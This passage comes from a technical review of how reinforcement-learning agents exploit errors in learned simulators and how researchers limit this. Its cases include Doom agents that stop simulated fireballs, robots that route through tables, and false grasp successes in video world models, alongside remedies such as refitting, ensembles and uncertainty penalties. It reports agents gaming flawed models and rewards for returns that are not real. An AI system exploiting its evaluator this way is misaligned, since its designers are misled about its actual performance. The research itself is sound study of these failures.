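More computation reduces ε_π and more data reduces ε_M, but ε_M is under a square root, so reducing it a hundredfold reduces its term only tenfold. D is the difference, on a scale from 0 to 1, between where the best policy goes in the real environment and where it goes in the simulator. For the robot that always goes left, the other two terms are zero, but D is large because turning right leads quickly to the door in the real environment and into a long detour in the simulator. The theorem guarantees a near-optimal policy at equilibrium only if D is small, a condition Rajeswaran and colleagues leave out of their summary. They acknowledge that the game can have several equilibria of different quality, and suggest starting rollouts from a wide range of states. A robot that sometimes starts to the right of the table would record the shorter route.

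Rajeswaran and colleagues compared four update schedules on simulated robot tasks, including turning an object with a three-fingered claw and rotating a pen in a robotic hand. When both learners took small steps at the same time, training was slow but eventually reached a success rate of nearly 100%. When both optimised fully at the same time, training made no consistent progress, because each had adapted to an outdated version of the other.

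The two remaining schedules treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. Here the follower learns fast and the leader slowly. Performance rose almost steadily with either learner as leader, and on these tasks it rose faster when the policy led. The roles mattered more when the researchers changed the task halfway through training. The schedule with the policy as leader recovered sooner after they changed the length of a robot arm's forearm, because its simulator refits quickly to recent data. When they moved the arm's targets instead, the schedule with the simulator as leader recovered sooner, because its simulator learns from the data of all earlier policies and is accurate over a wider area. Pooling data this way still can't correct the simulator in regions that none of those policies visited.

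Making the simulator the leader also carries a danger that the algorithm avoids only because it approximates the gradient. The leader's exact objective is to minimise its error on data from whichever policy it induces, which is the performative risk again. Suppose the right route crosses gravel that the network cannot model. The simulator can eliminate this error by predicting that the gravel is impassable, because the agent then never drives there. The exact objective therefore rewards creating blind spots. Rajeswaran and colleagues leave out the part of the gradient that describes how the policy responds to the simulator, so each update treats the recordings as fixed and does not reward steering the agent away. They suggest restoring the full gradient in future work, which would bring this incentive back.

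The theorem also requires a policy that is close to globally optimal in the simulator. With large networks, a limited number of gradient steps may reach only a local optimum, and it is hard to measure how far that optimum is from the best policy.

### One objective for both learners

The methods above give the two learners different objectives. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, give them the same one, so that the simulator improves in ways that matter for control. Both learners maximise the discounted sum, over simulated rollouts, of a modified reward:

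r̃ = (1 − γ) log r + log(p/q) − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ).

Here r is the original reward, which must be positive; p is the real probability of the simulated next state; and q is the simulator's probability for that state. The ratio p/q penalises transitions that are more common in the simulator than in reality. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, for any simulator and policy, the objective never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's real expected return, so raising the objective raises the guaranteed minimum for that return.

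The simulator that maximises this objective is nevertheless biased toward high returns. According to the paper, it gives each rollout τ the probability

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′),

where R is the rollout's return and the sum runs over all rollouts. The published proof concerns a tighter variant of the objective, for which the researchers have no training algorithm yet, but the simpler objective involves the same trade-off between return and realism.

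Suppose a slippery route gets the robot to the door early on one attempt in ten, for a return of 0.54, and otherwise gives a return of 0.01. The real average is 0.063. The formula raises the probability of early arrival from 10% to 86%, so the average return in the simulator is 0.46, more than seven times too high. The penalty cancels this bias exactly, because adding log(p/q) to the logarithm of the return gives log 0.063, the logarithm of the real average, for both outcomes. The bias is therefore harmless as long as the policy's score includes the full penalty. If the real outcome is certain, the bias disappears, because any probability on an impossible outcome incurs an infinite penalty.

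In a grid-world test, random disturbances pushed the agent equally in all directions, but in the learned simulator they pushed it toward the goal. The agent learned faster than one that practised in an exact model, probably because it found the goal sooner. In another test, Eysenbach and colleagues made the simulator too coarse to represent obstacles accurately. The agent solved the task with the penalty, but without it the agent tried to go through a wall and failed.

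On larger simulated robot tasks, however, the penalty discouraged exploration and hurt performance. The researchers therefore removed it from the policy's reward but kept rewarding the simulator for high returns, so the guarantee no longer applied. The simulator's predictions then became visibly biased in the policy's favor. In one task, a puck slid toward the gripper before the gripper touched it, and in another, a running robot became more likely to stay upright after tripping. Both tasks have deterministic dynamics, so an ideal simulator would have shown no bias. But a network of limited capacity treats detail too fine for it to represent as random, which lets it skew its predictions toward favorable outcomes.

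The method still roughly matched the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues on three locomotion tasks and beat it on a set of manipulation tasks with complicated contacts. Its estimates of future return were also more accurate on a drawer-opening task. One likely reason is that the simulator had to produce transitions that a classifier trained to detect simulated ones would mistake for real, which limited how optimistic it could become. The method also uses this classifier to estimate p/q, since p is unknown. The lower bound holds only if the classifier is perfect, which is unrealistic for a trained network, especially where it has seen no real transitions.

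An earlier joint method, variational model-based policy optimisation, maximises an upper bound on return instead. Its objective is approximately the average return plus a multiple of the variance, so it favours policies with more variable returns. In a three-state test, an agent trained with this method chose the state with a slightly higher reward, even though wind pushed it out of that state half the time and a safer state earned more on average.

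### A critic trained to find errors

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* makes the learners opponents. The simulator M̂ minimises the largest error in any policy's value:

min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real environment. Because of the absolute value, underrating the right route by 0.33 costs the simulator as much as overrating it by 0.33 would. The maximum covers all policies, so the error counts even if the current agent always goes left. A simulator with a worst-case error of ε can cost the agent at most 2ε in real return, by the same argument as for the simulation lemma.

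Searching all policies directly is impractical, so the algorithm searches for errors in single transitions.

1. Train a critic, a network that separates real transitions from simulated ones. Its scores estimate how far the simulator's predictions are from the real outcomes.
2. Refit the simulator to reduce this distance.
3. Train a separate data-collecting policy whose reward is the simulator's error.
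4. Run that policy in the real environment, add the new transitions, and repeat.

The central theorem bounds the worst error in any policy's value by γL times the largest total one-step error that a policy can accumulate, where L limits how quickly a policy's value can change between nearby states. The paper calls this a duality, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so a policy may find many errors that don't affect the return. The paper's example is a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static can still give every policy its correct value, but a critic that compares complete states would count the mismatch. The authors concede that the change from policies to single transitions makes the method focus less on errors that matter to a policy.

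The guarantees for the trained simulator also require coverage, which means that the share of time any policy of interest spends in each part of the environment is at most a fixed multiple of that part's share of the data. Active sampling is meant to achieve this but cannot ensure it. The limit L is doubtful near obstacles, where a 1 cm shift can determine whether the robot passes the table or gets stuck. The convergence proof assumes that the simulator's objective is convex, but it is convex only in the predicted probabilities, not in a network's weights.

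In an example of the intended behaviour, an agent has to cross a plane divided by a wall with one narrow gap, where wind pushes it downward. The initial data contained too few transitions near the gap for the simulator to learn the wind. The critic's error estimates were high at the wall and in the gap, the next rounds sampled heavily there, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

On five control benchmarks, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in sensitive regions such as ground contacts and joint limits. On the pendulum benchmark, error in the sensitive regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison simulator learned only from the initial data, which deliberately under-represented the sensitive regions, so the extra sampling may explain much of the gain.

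A stronger test trained new policies entirely inside the finished simulators. After a million real steps of data collection, policies from the critic-guided simulator came close to the best real return on all four tasks, while those from a conventional simulator failed on three. But the conventional simulator used a standard prediction loss, and its data came from a policy that pursued the task reward. The improvement could therefore come from the new loss, from exploring where the simulator is wrong, or from both.

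The method also requires sampling the real environment freely. A physical robot that seeks out the simulator's errors may collide with a table.

### Flattering worlds and blind spots

These objectives differ in whether the simulator can improve its score by predicting higher returns at the expense of accuracy. It cannot do so under the prediction losses of Ross and Bagnell or of Rajeswaran and colleagues. Refitting tends to correct accidental overrating, so the lasting danger is a blind spot, where the simulator is wrong but no real data is collected to correct it. The critic-guided method penalises both overrating and underrating and looks for blind spots, but it can find only those that its real sampling reaches.

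Under the joint objectives, a higher predicted return improves the simulator's score, so the optimal simulator overstates returns. A generator that empties the room to raise the robot's success rate responds to a similar incentive. When outcomes are random, more data does not remove the overstatement. Only the realism penalty protects the agent from it, and the practical version of *Mismatched No More* removes that penalty from the policy's reward. The simulator can also remain wrong in places the agent never visits, because the classifier has no real transitions from those places to compare with simulated ones.

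## Experiments where the true environment is known

In a video game or a physics benchmark, researchers have both the learned simulator and the program it imitates. They can run the same policy in both and measure directly how far the return in the simulator exceeds or falls short of the real return. They can also change a single component, such as the simulator's randomness, then retrain, measure again, and attribute any change in the gap to that component.

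The benchmarks that allow this control are far simpler than a real room, and the program supplies an exact score. A physical robot may have to compute its reward from camera images, and Ibarz, Tan and colleagues warn in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that a planner can exploit errors in the reward as well as in the predictions. The experiments below also use fixed tasks, so generator drift cannot occur in them.

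### Monsters that stopped firing

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent for Take Cover, a scenario in the shooting game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the task. They recorded 10,000 games of random play and fitted a simulator to them, a network that predicts the next compressed frame and whether the agent dies. The agent was a linear formula with 1,088 weights, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned entirely inside the simulator.

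Even this small agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Its inputs included the simulator's internal memory, which no player of the real game can see. The agent could therefore learn which movements pushed that memory into states without fireballs.

The remedy was to make the simulator more random. At each step the network predicts several possible outcomes, such as a monster firing or holding fire, and picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At low temperature the simulator nearly always picks the most likely outcome, and at high temperature it picks unlikely ones more often. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and averaged their real scores over 100 games.

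| Temperature | Imagined score | Real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the agents with nearly perfect scores in the simulator had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator could not switch to the outcome in which a fireball forms, so the monsters did not fire whatever the agent did. The agent did not have to search for an exploit, because almost any policy scored well and training had no basis for selecting among them.

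At a temperature of 1.00 the monsters did fire, but the imagined score still exceeded the real score by 277 steps. At 1.15 the real score was higher, by 174 steps. Randomness makes an exploit unreliable, because a movement that suppresses a fireball in one random draw may fail in the next, while dodging works in most draws. At 1.30 the simulated fireballs moved so erratically that the agent sometimes died for no visible reason, which left less to learn. The real score fell by about a third, although the agent became more consistent, with the standard deviation falling from 556 steps to 139.

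An engineer who chose the temperature by the agent's score in the learned simulator would have picked 0.10, the setting with the worst score in the real environment. Finding the best setting required playing games in the real environment. Neither adding randomness nor drawing more samples gives much protection against an error that is present in every sample.

### Ensembles and short rollouts

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) replaced the single simulator with an ensemble of networks trained on the same recordings but starting from different random weights. The networks tend to agree where recordings are plentiful and to extrapolate differently elsewhere. Each imagined step uses one network chosen at random. Suppose one network in five predicts that the robot can pass through the table, and passing through takes three steps. The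 robot then gets through only if that network is chosen for all three steps, which happens in 0.8% of attempts.

Training pauses and the agent collects new real data once fewer than 70% of the networks in the ensemble predict that the updated policy is an improvement. On simulated locomotion tasks, policies trained with five, ten or twenty networks did better than policies trained with one. The ensemble doesn't protect against mistakes that all the networks make, which can easily happen because they are trained on the same recordings.

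Janner and colleagues, whose method branches short rollouts from recorded states, varied the rollout length on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Single-step rollouts were already hard to beat, although gradually lengthening them during training worked best. They also scored a trained policy in both the learned simulator and the true environment, and the two returns were highly correlated. Across their tasks, the imagined returns tended to be too low. This fits the theory of the safe horizon. However, their simulator was also an ensemble, so the short rollouts may not fully explain these results.

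Short rollouts also introduce error, because the agent needs a value estimate for everything that happens after the last imagined step. Errors in that estimate replace the prediction errors from the later steps of a longer rollout.

### Penalties for uncertainty

When no new data can be collected, the agent can be made to avoid places the simulator does not know. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the predicted reward r̂:

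r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u estimates the simulator's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If λu is always at least as large as the loss in return that the simulator's error can cause, the penalised imagined return never exceeds the real return. An agent that raises the penalised return therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for the real one.

The route through the table shows how much the agent's choice depends on λ. In the simulator, this route earns 0.54 and the route around the table earns 0.36. Suppose the robot is inside the table at steps 5, 6 and 7. A penalty of 0.1 per step, after discounting, lowers the imagined return to 0.32, so the agent goes around. A penalty of 0.05 lowers it only to 0.43, so the agent still drives at the table. But the penalty depends only on the simulator's uncertainty, not on the direction of its error,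 so the larger penalty would also make the agent reject a real 12-step shortcut that was equally unfamiliar.

When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, the effect was small on one set of mixed recordings of a simulated cheetah. But when the cheetah had to learn to jump from recordings of running, the average score collapsed and scores varied enormously between training runs.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2020) uses a threshold instead. If the networks disagree by more than a set amount, the rollout moves to a low-reward absorbing state, which the agent cannot leave. With this rule, performance in the real environment rose almost steadily during training, whereas it was highly unstable without it. Even the version without the rule often matched the best methods of the time that learned from recordings without a simulator.

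Both methods fail if the networks agree on a wrong prediction, because u is then small where a penalty is needed. A badly scaled penalty can also do harm. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, added such a penalty to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans a few steps ahead in its learned simulator before every action. Their u is the average of five value networks' predictions multiplied by the standard deviation of those predictions. With it, the average score on eight simulated humanoid tasks fell from 761 to 166.

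Nearly all of the loss came from one task, reaching for a point with the left hand, where the score fell from 5,037 to 399. The average over the other seven fell only from 150 to 133. The penalty's formula may explain the difference. Doubling every reward doubles both the average and the standard deviation, which quadruples the penalty but only doubles the return. With one fixed λ, the penalty therefore most affects tasks with large scores, such as reaching. BMPC, a related agent with more accurate value estimates, also did worse at reaching with the penalty, but its average over the other seven tasks rose from 289 to 370. An audit of a walking robot's simulator, discussed below, found another penalty that backfired.

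### Predicting where the simulator will fail

Ensembles take a lot of compute when the simulator is a large video model. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for warning signs inside a single model. They trained a simulator with 350 million parameters on 200 control tasks and games, held back ten more tasks, and kept the true environment of every task available for comparison.

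They describe three kinds of hallucination, their term for predictions that look plausible but depart from the true dynamics. In the first, the network that compresses each image encodes the scene incorrectly, for example by replacing the walls of an unfamiliar maze with those of a maze from training. In the second, the simulator ignores the agent's action and produces a typical continuation. In the third, an imagined sequence contains an impossible event, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point.

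Three signals serve as warnings, and none needs extra training:

- how much a predicted frame changes when the model decodes it into an image and compresses it again;
- how much the prediction shifts during the last stages of its computation;
- how much predictions differ when the model starts from different random noise.

On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal's rank correlation with rollout quality had a magnitude of about 0.80. Some of this correlation may reflect the amount of on-screen motion. Hansen and Wang divide each signal by the amount of motion, and they measure quality against a baseline that repeats the last frame, which does badly in fast scenes. Fast motion therefore both lowers the signal and improves the simulator's relative score. At detecting rollouts no better than the baseline, motion alone scored 0.927 and the three signals scored between 0.919 and 0.939, where 0.5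 is chance and 1 is perfect. The signals had a clearer advantage at detecting ignored actions, scoring 0.868 to 0.887 against 0.803 for motion alone.

Hansen and Wang then used the first signal to choose which data to collect. Before acting, the system imagined several action sequences and carried out the one with the highest predicted hallucination. They compared this "curiosity" method with other ways of collecting 50 recordings for each of the ten unfamiliar tasks. They retrained the simulator on each set, planned with it, and scored the plans in the true environment. Random actions score 0.118 on this scale.

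| Added recordings | Image accuracy relative to repeating the last frame (decibels) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.5 | 0.276 |
| Agent does nothing | +0.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 0.390 |

Data collected through curiosity gave results close to those from expert data, without needing an expert. More surprisingly, recordings of an idle or random agent (second and third rows) made the predicted images far more accurate but the plans worse. These recordings contain few of the states that a good plan passes through, so this is an example of objective mismatch in a controlled setting. The scores come from three episodes per task, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

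The results support the claim that many hallucinations come from missing data, at least at this scale and in simulated tasks. However, Hansen and Wang studied planning and did not train a policy against the warning signals. A policy trained this way might find errors that the signals miss.

### Repairing the simulator by comparison

Collecting more data is not always possible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose to correct a simulator with human judgments about its output. A person compares two short imagined sequences and picks the more physically realistic one. The simulator assigns each sequence σ a log-likelihood,

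ℓ(σ) = Σ log T̂(s′ | s, a),

where T̂ is the learned transition model and the sum runs over the steps. The predicted probability that the person prefers σ₁ to σ₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁))).

Training adjusts the simulator until these probabilities match the person's choices, which makes realistic transitions more likely relative to unrealistic ones. The person must be asked which sequence is more realistic. If asked which is more successful, they might choose the one where the robot drives through the table, because that robot arrives first, and their answer would reinforce the error.

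A single choice carries little information. With randomly selected comparisons, the method needed about a million choices to match what the simulator learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore concentrates the comparisons where the three networks in an ensemble disagree. In one experiment, each network first learned a maze from 500 transitions, and the researchers then used 1,600 choices for repairs. The figures are the percentage of transitions the simulator predicted correctly.

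| Maze size | Before repair | Random comparisons | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 96.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6 | 93.2 | 97.2 |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8 | 92.3 | 94.4 |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9 | 93.2 | 94.9 |

RENEW's lead over random comparisons shrank from 6.8 points in the smallest maze to 1.7 in the largest, which has sixteen times as many cells for the same number of choices. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved a trained simulator, whereas random comparisons made it worse. On two tasks with continuous motion, random comparisons beat RENEW when each question offered two candidates, because disagreement was a less reliable indicator of error on those tasks.

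A program that knew the true maze, rather than a person, made every choice without mistakes, so the experiment tests the learning rule but not how well human judgment would work. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured prediction accuracy, not the returns of policies trained in the repaired simulators, and the two can differ considerably. If errors were spread evenly, the repair would raise the chance of an error-free 20-step rollout in the 10 × 10 maze from 7% to 57%. But a policy that searches for shortcuts doesn't sample errors evenly, and a single wall that the simulator wrongly lets it pass through may be enough to give it a false shortcut.

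### Small gaps when the agent replans

An agent does not always exploit errors in its learned simulator. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and real returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing a two-link pendulum upright, and found only small differences. They used three training runs with ten test episodes each, and no uncertainty penalty. They suggest the differences were small because the planner looked only 15 steps ahead and because it replanned from a new real observation at every step, which kept errors from building up over an episode.

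Prediction errors also do less harm in planning than in training. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that a planner uses predictions to choose the next action, whereas training in a simulator passes prediction errors into the policy and its value estimates. Acrobot is also only one task. The agent averaged 147 points out of a possible 1,000 on it, and the predictions might not be as accurate for a stronger agent.

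Value estimates were less reliable on Dog Run, a task in which the agent controls a simulated dog by setting 38 numbers at each step. TD-MPC2 overestimated its returns early in training and underestimated them by the end. Spieler and Behnke also used TD-MPC2's value networks to estimate the value of episodes from BMPC, under which the dog runs much better. Networks from an agent trained without a planner gave nearly the same low value to every episode. Networks from an agent whose planner had tried many random actions during training made much smaller errors, though their estimates were still too low. Theory predicts poor estimates for good episodes, because an agent that never runs well has no recordings of good running.

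The same experiments help explain why uncertainty is a useful but imperfect guide. When BMPC acted without a planner, disagreement among its value networks was a better sign of a low episode return (rank correlation of −0.93 with return) than of a large value error (0.68 with the size of the error).

### Agents trained wholly in imagination

The largest test of whether skills from a learned simulator carry over to the real environment is the Dreamer series. The third version, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), kept playing the real game of Minecraft and refitting its simulator. Within 100 million real steps (about 58 days of continuous play at the game's normal speed), every agent trained this way found a diamond, a rare item that requires a long chain of tools.

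*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent trained without practice in the real environment. Dreamer 4 learned a simulator from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, copied the players' behaviour, and then improved that policy by reinforcement learning in the simulator alone. This is a hard case for a frozen simulator because, according to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), such a simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

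The finished agent then played 1,000 one-hour episodes of the real game. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. It succeeded more often and reached each milestone faster than the same policy had after imitation alone, before practising in the simulator. This advantage was larger for harder items. At least some of the skills it learned in the simulator therefore carried over to the real game.

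Several design choices limited exploitation:

- A penalty discouraged the policy from moving far from the copied human behaviour.
- Imagined rollouts started from recorded moments of play.
- The policy could see which task it was pursuing, but the simulator's predictions could not depend on the task.
- The simulator learned from an even sample of the recordings, while the policy copied only sequences in which a player succeeded.

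The last two choices guard against a simulator that overestimates the agent's success. In recordings chosen for success, a player who starts to craft a pickaxe nearly always ends up with one. A simulator fitted to them could learn to predict that crafting succeeds whatever the agent does. Hafner and colleagues kept those recordings out of the simulator's training to avoid what they call "optimistic generations".

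A person playing inside the simulator completed 14 of 16 test tasks, but inventory items sometimes changed unexpectedly, and the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds. In Oasis, an older Minecraft simulator, a player could complete 5 of the 16 tasks. Oasis tended to add large structures after the player had placed a few blocks, so an agent rewarded for building could have earned credit for walls it hadn't built.

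Success in the real game measures the net benefit of imagined practice, but not the gap between imagined and real performance. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in 29% of real episodes might do so in 35% of imagined ones or in 90%. If it were 90%, most of the agent's apparent skill in imagination would be spurious.

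## Robot trials: from hand-written simulators to video world models

A controller that works in simulation often fails on the physical robot, a problem roboticists call the reality gap. The problem predates learned simulators, because hand-written physics also contains errors that a controller can exploit. In *Noise and the Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey evolved controllers for a small wheeled robot in simulation and then ran them on the real machine. Transfer was best when the simulator was about as noisy as the robot, and worse with no noise or twice the robot's level. In both this study and Ha and Schmidhuber's temperature experiment, moderate randomness worked best because it made exploits unreliable.

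Domain randomisation extends the idea from noise to the simulator's settings. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images, and randomised the textures, lighting and camera positions so that real images would look like one more variation. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Other researchers, including Muratore and colleagues, randomise the physics, so that a trick that works at only one value of friction earns little reward on average.

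Varying the physics is much harder when the simulator is a video generator. It has no friction coefficient to change, because whatever it has learned about friction is spread over billions of weights. Engineers can start each video from different random noise, but every video comes from the same weights and can repeat the same mistake. Recent robot projects have therefore focused on limiting how the policy uses the video model.

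### WoVR: practice inside a video model

The policies in these projects are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. They first learn by imitating human demonstrations. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) then improves such a policy by reinforcement learning inside a video model.

The researchers started from Wan2.2, a general video generator with about 5 billion parameters, and replaced its text prompt with the robot's actions. The model generates a few frames, the policy chooses its next actions based on them, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle, the model also receives the episode's first frame and the four most recent ones. The first frame fixes the layout of the scene, so objects are less likely to drift or disappear. Removing it raised a standard measure of video error over 512 frames from 73 to 124. During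 training, they also added noise to the recent frames to make the model more robust to errors in its own output.

For each predicted frame, a small image classifier estimates the probability that the task is complete and assigns a reward of 1 if it is at least 0.5. Learned networks therefore produce both the predicted outcome and its reward. In one example, the video model shows the gripper grasping an object, but the grasp fails in reality. The classifier can label such a video correctly and still reward a failed grasp.

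False successes do particular harm under GRPO, the training algorithm. The policy makes a group of attempts from the same starting point, and training makes the actions from better-than-average attempts more likely. Suppose eight attempts would all fail in reality, but the video shows one succeeding. The update then makes the actions from that attempt more likely and those from the other seven less likely.

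To reduce such errors, WoVR applies the short-rollout method of Janner and colleagues. It starts some imagined attempts close to the point where the policy tends to fail, such as just before a grasp, so the video model has to predict only the decisive part of the task.

WoVR also refits the video model once, partway through training:

1. The imitation-trained policy performs 1,500 attempts, and the researchers fit the video model to them.
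2. The policy trains inside the frozen model.
3. The improved policy performs another 1,000 attempts in the true environment.
4. The researchers refit the model on the old and new attempts together, and the policy resumes training in it.

### What the refit contributed

The main experiments used LIBERO, a benchmark of tabletop tasks. Starting from a policy trained on one demonstration per task, WoVR raised average success over four groups of ten tasks from 40.5% to 69.5%. Direct reinforcement learning with the same number of benchmark attempts reached 44.6%, and WMPO, an earlier method with a frozen video model, reached 50.9%.

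Before the refit, success in imagination could keep rising while success lagged behind in what Jiang and colleagues call the real environment, which is LIBERO's hand-written physics simulator. After the refit, the two moved closer together. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but other things may have contributed to the gap, since a learned classifier scores the imagined attempts and some of them start partway through the task. Because the "real" environment is itself a simulator, these results do not measure the gap to a physical robot.

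An ablation, which removes one component at a time, separates the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its source. It covers two of the four task groups, Spatial and Object.

| Training | Spatial (%) | Object (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 36.4 | 50.0 |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.4 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.5 |
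| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 84.2 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| The same, without starts near critical states | 81.6 | 77.8 | 79.7 |

Another thousand attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. Both totals were 2,500 attempts, so the 5-point difference came from which policy collected the data. This fits the theory of refitting, in which data from the current policy correct the simulator errors it has begun to exploit. But most of the improvement, 25.8 of 32.5 points, was achieved with a frozen simulator.

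### Four ways to limit false successes

Several later methods tackle the same problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the video model frozen and reduce the reward for imagined clips that look unreliable. They train a separate network to give each eight-frame clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1. Its training targets come from comparing predicted clips with recorded ones on object appearance, depth, motion and image quality. The reward R then becomes

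R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where α sets the strength of the penalty.

On 50 clips that people had labelled, the scorer achieved 0.94 at distinguishing hallucinated clips from accurate ones, where 0.5 is chance. Image quality alone scored 0.31, worse than chance, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

The reward formula is weaker than the scorer. With α = 0.3, the setting used in most of the experiments, even a completely hallucinated success keeps 70% of its reward, while an accurately simulated failure gets none. GRPO also divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. If a group contains one false success and seven failures, the penalty shrinks the only non-zero reward and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the update does not change. The penalty can help only when the group also contains successes that are more believable.

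The gains were correspondingly uneven. After 200 training steps, the penalty raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on Spatial and from 49.6% to 52.2% on Object, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third group, Goal. With α = 1, success on Goal reached 66.2%. Choosing α this way requires tests in the true environment, as choosing the temperature did in the Doom experiment.

*Trust-Calibrated VLA Policy Post-Training with Evolving Imagination* (2026) describes a method called MERL, which refits its simulator repeatedly and controls how much the policy learns from it. After each refit, the system replays recorded actions in the simulator and compares the predicted images and progress scores with the recorded ones. A large error reduces both the share of imagined data in the next update and the length of imagined rollouts. The reason for reducing both is a bound on the distortion in training,

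Δ ≤ Kρhε,

where ρ is the share of imagined data, h the rollout length, ε the simulator's error and K a constant for the task. Halving both ρ and h cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound assumes that ε covers the error at every step, but the system measures only an average.

A second network predicts the error of each imagined clip, and clips with high predicted errors enter training less often and carry less weight. Because the predicted error includes error in the progress score, a clip that overstates progress can be downweighted even if its images look right. The correlation between predicted and measured errors was 0.68, and somewhat lower deeper into a rollout.

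MERL also keeps learning from attempts in the true environment, here LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with altered conditions. Every method in this comparison had the same number of these attempts.

| Training after imitation | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.2 |
| True attempts only | 77.2 |
| Plus a frozen simulator | 73.3 |
| Plus a frozen simulator with trust controls | 75.1 |
| Plus a refitted simulator | 76.2 |
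| Plus a refitted simulator with trust controls (MERL) | 79.7 |

Adding a frozen simulator made the policy worse than using no simulator, and refitting the simulator alone did not fully restore performance. Training in the simulator improved the final policy only with both refitting and trust controls.

*WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shortens the imagined attempts further. Its hardest task, packing a phone into a box, takes about 700 control steps in four stages. When the video model simulated the task from the beginning, it increasingly overestimated the success rates of the later stages. Its estimates stayed closer to the real rates when it started each stage from a recorded state. WoVR+ therefore trains each stage separately, with its own recorded starting states and success classifier.

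However, short rollouts were not enough on their own. Zhou and colleagues first chose starting stages in proportion to how often full attempts reached them, so the robot got little practice at the last stage. It then packed the phone in 4 of 20 trials, compared with 6 of 20 after imitation alone. Practising all four stages equally raised this to 15 of 20. Both versions used the same video model and the same short rollouts, so the difference came from how training time was divided, not from fewer false successes.

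In WoVR+, Zhou and colleagues also try to keep the policy's actions within what the video model can predict. Exploration normally adds separate random noise to each command in a sequence, which makes the arm jitter in ways the recordings seldom contain. They instead add the same random offset to every command in the sequence. On a bottle-adjusting task in a physics simulator, the success rate from 100 fixed starting states rose from 79% to 93% with the shared offset but fell to 77% with separate noise.

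*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator called Prophet and concentrates on the grader. For physical tasks, the grader is a frozen vision-language model that takes 20 frames of each imagined attempt and labels it a success or failure by majority vote over five answers. Training the policy cannot change the grader. But the grader is given only the imagined video, so if the video wrongly shows a tissue coming out of its box, the grader can describe the video correctly and still give the wrong reward.

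Zhang and colleagues built a better safeguard for LIBERO. They ran the same actions in the video model and in the physics simulator, then trained the judge to predict from the generated video whether the actions had succeeded in the simulator. If a grasp succeeds in the video but fails in the simulator, the attempt is labelled a failure, so the judge can learn to recognise false successes. They report that the resulting rewards were still noisy. The method also needs either a reliable simulator to supply the labels or a robot to perform every labelled attempt.

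### Simulators that have rarely seen failure

These methods all try to handle false successes after the video model has produced them, but one source of the problem is the training data. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) notes that robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. In such data, a gripper that closes near an object almost always lifts it, so a model can predict the outcome well without relying much on the exact movement.

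*MiraBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot simulators, includes an example in which the model produced a clean video of a robot lifting a milk carton, even though the written instruction specified that the lift would fail. If a simulator shows success whatever the robot does, every attempt in a group earns the same reward and GRPO provides no learning signal. If it shows success for only some failing actions, GRPO reinforces those actions.

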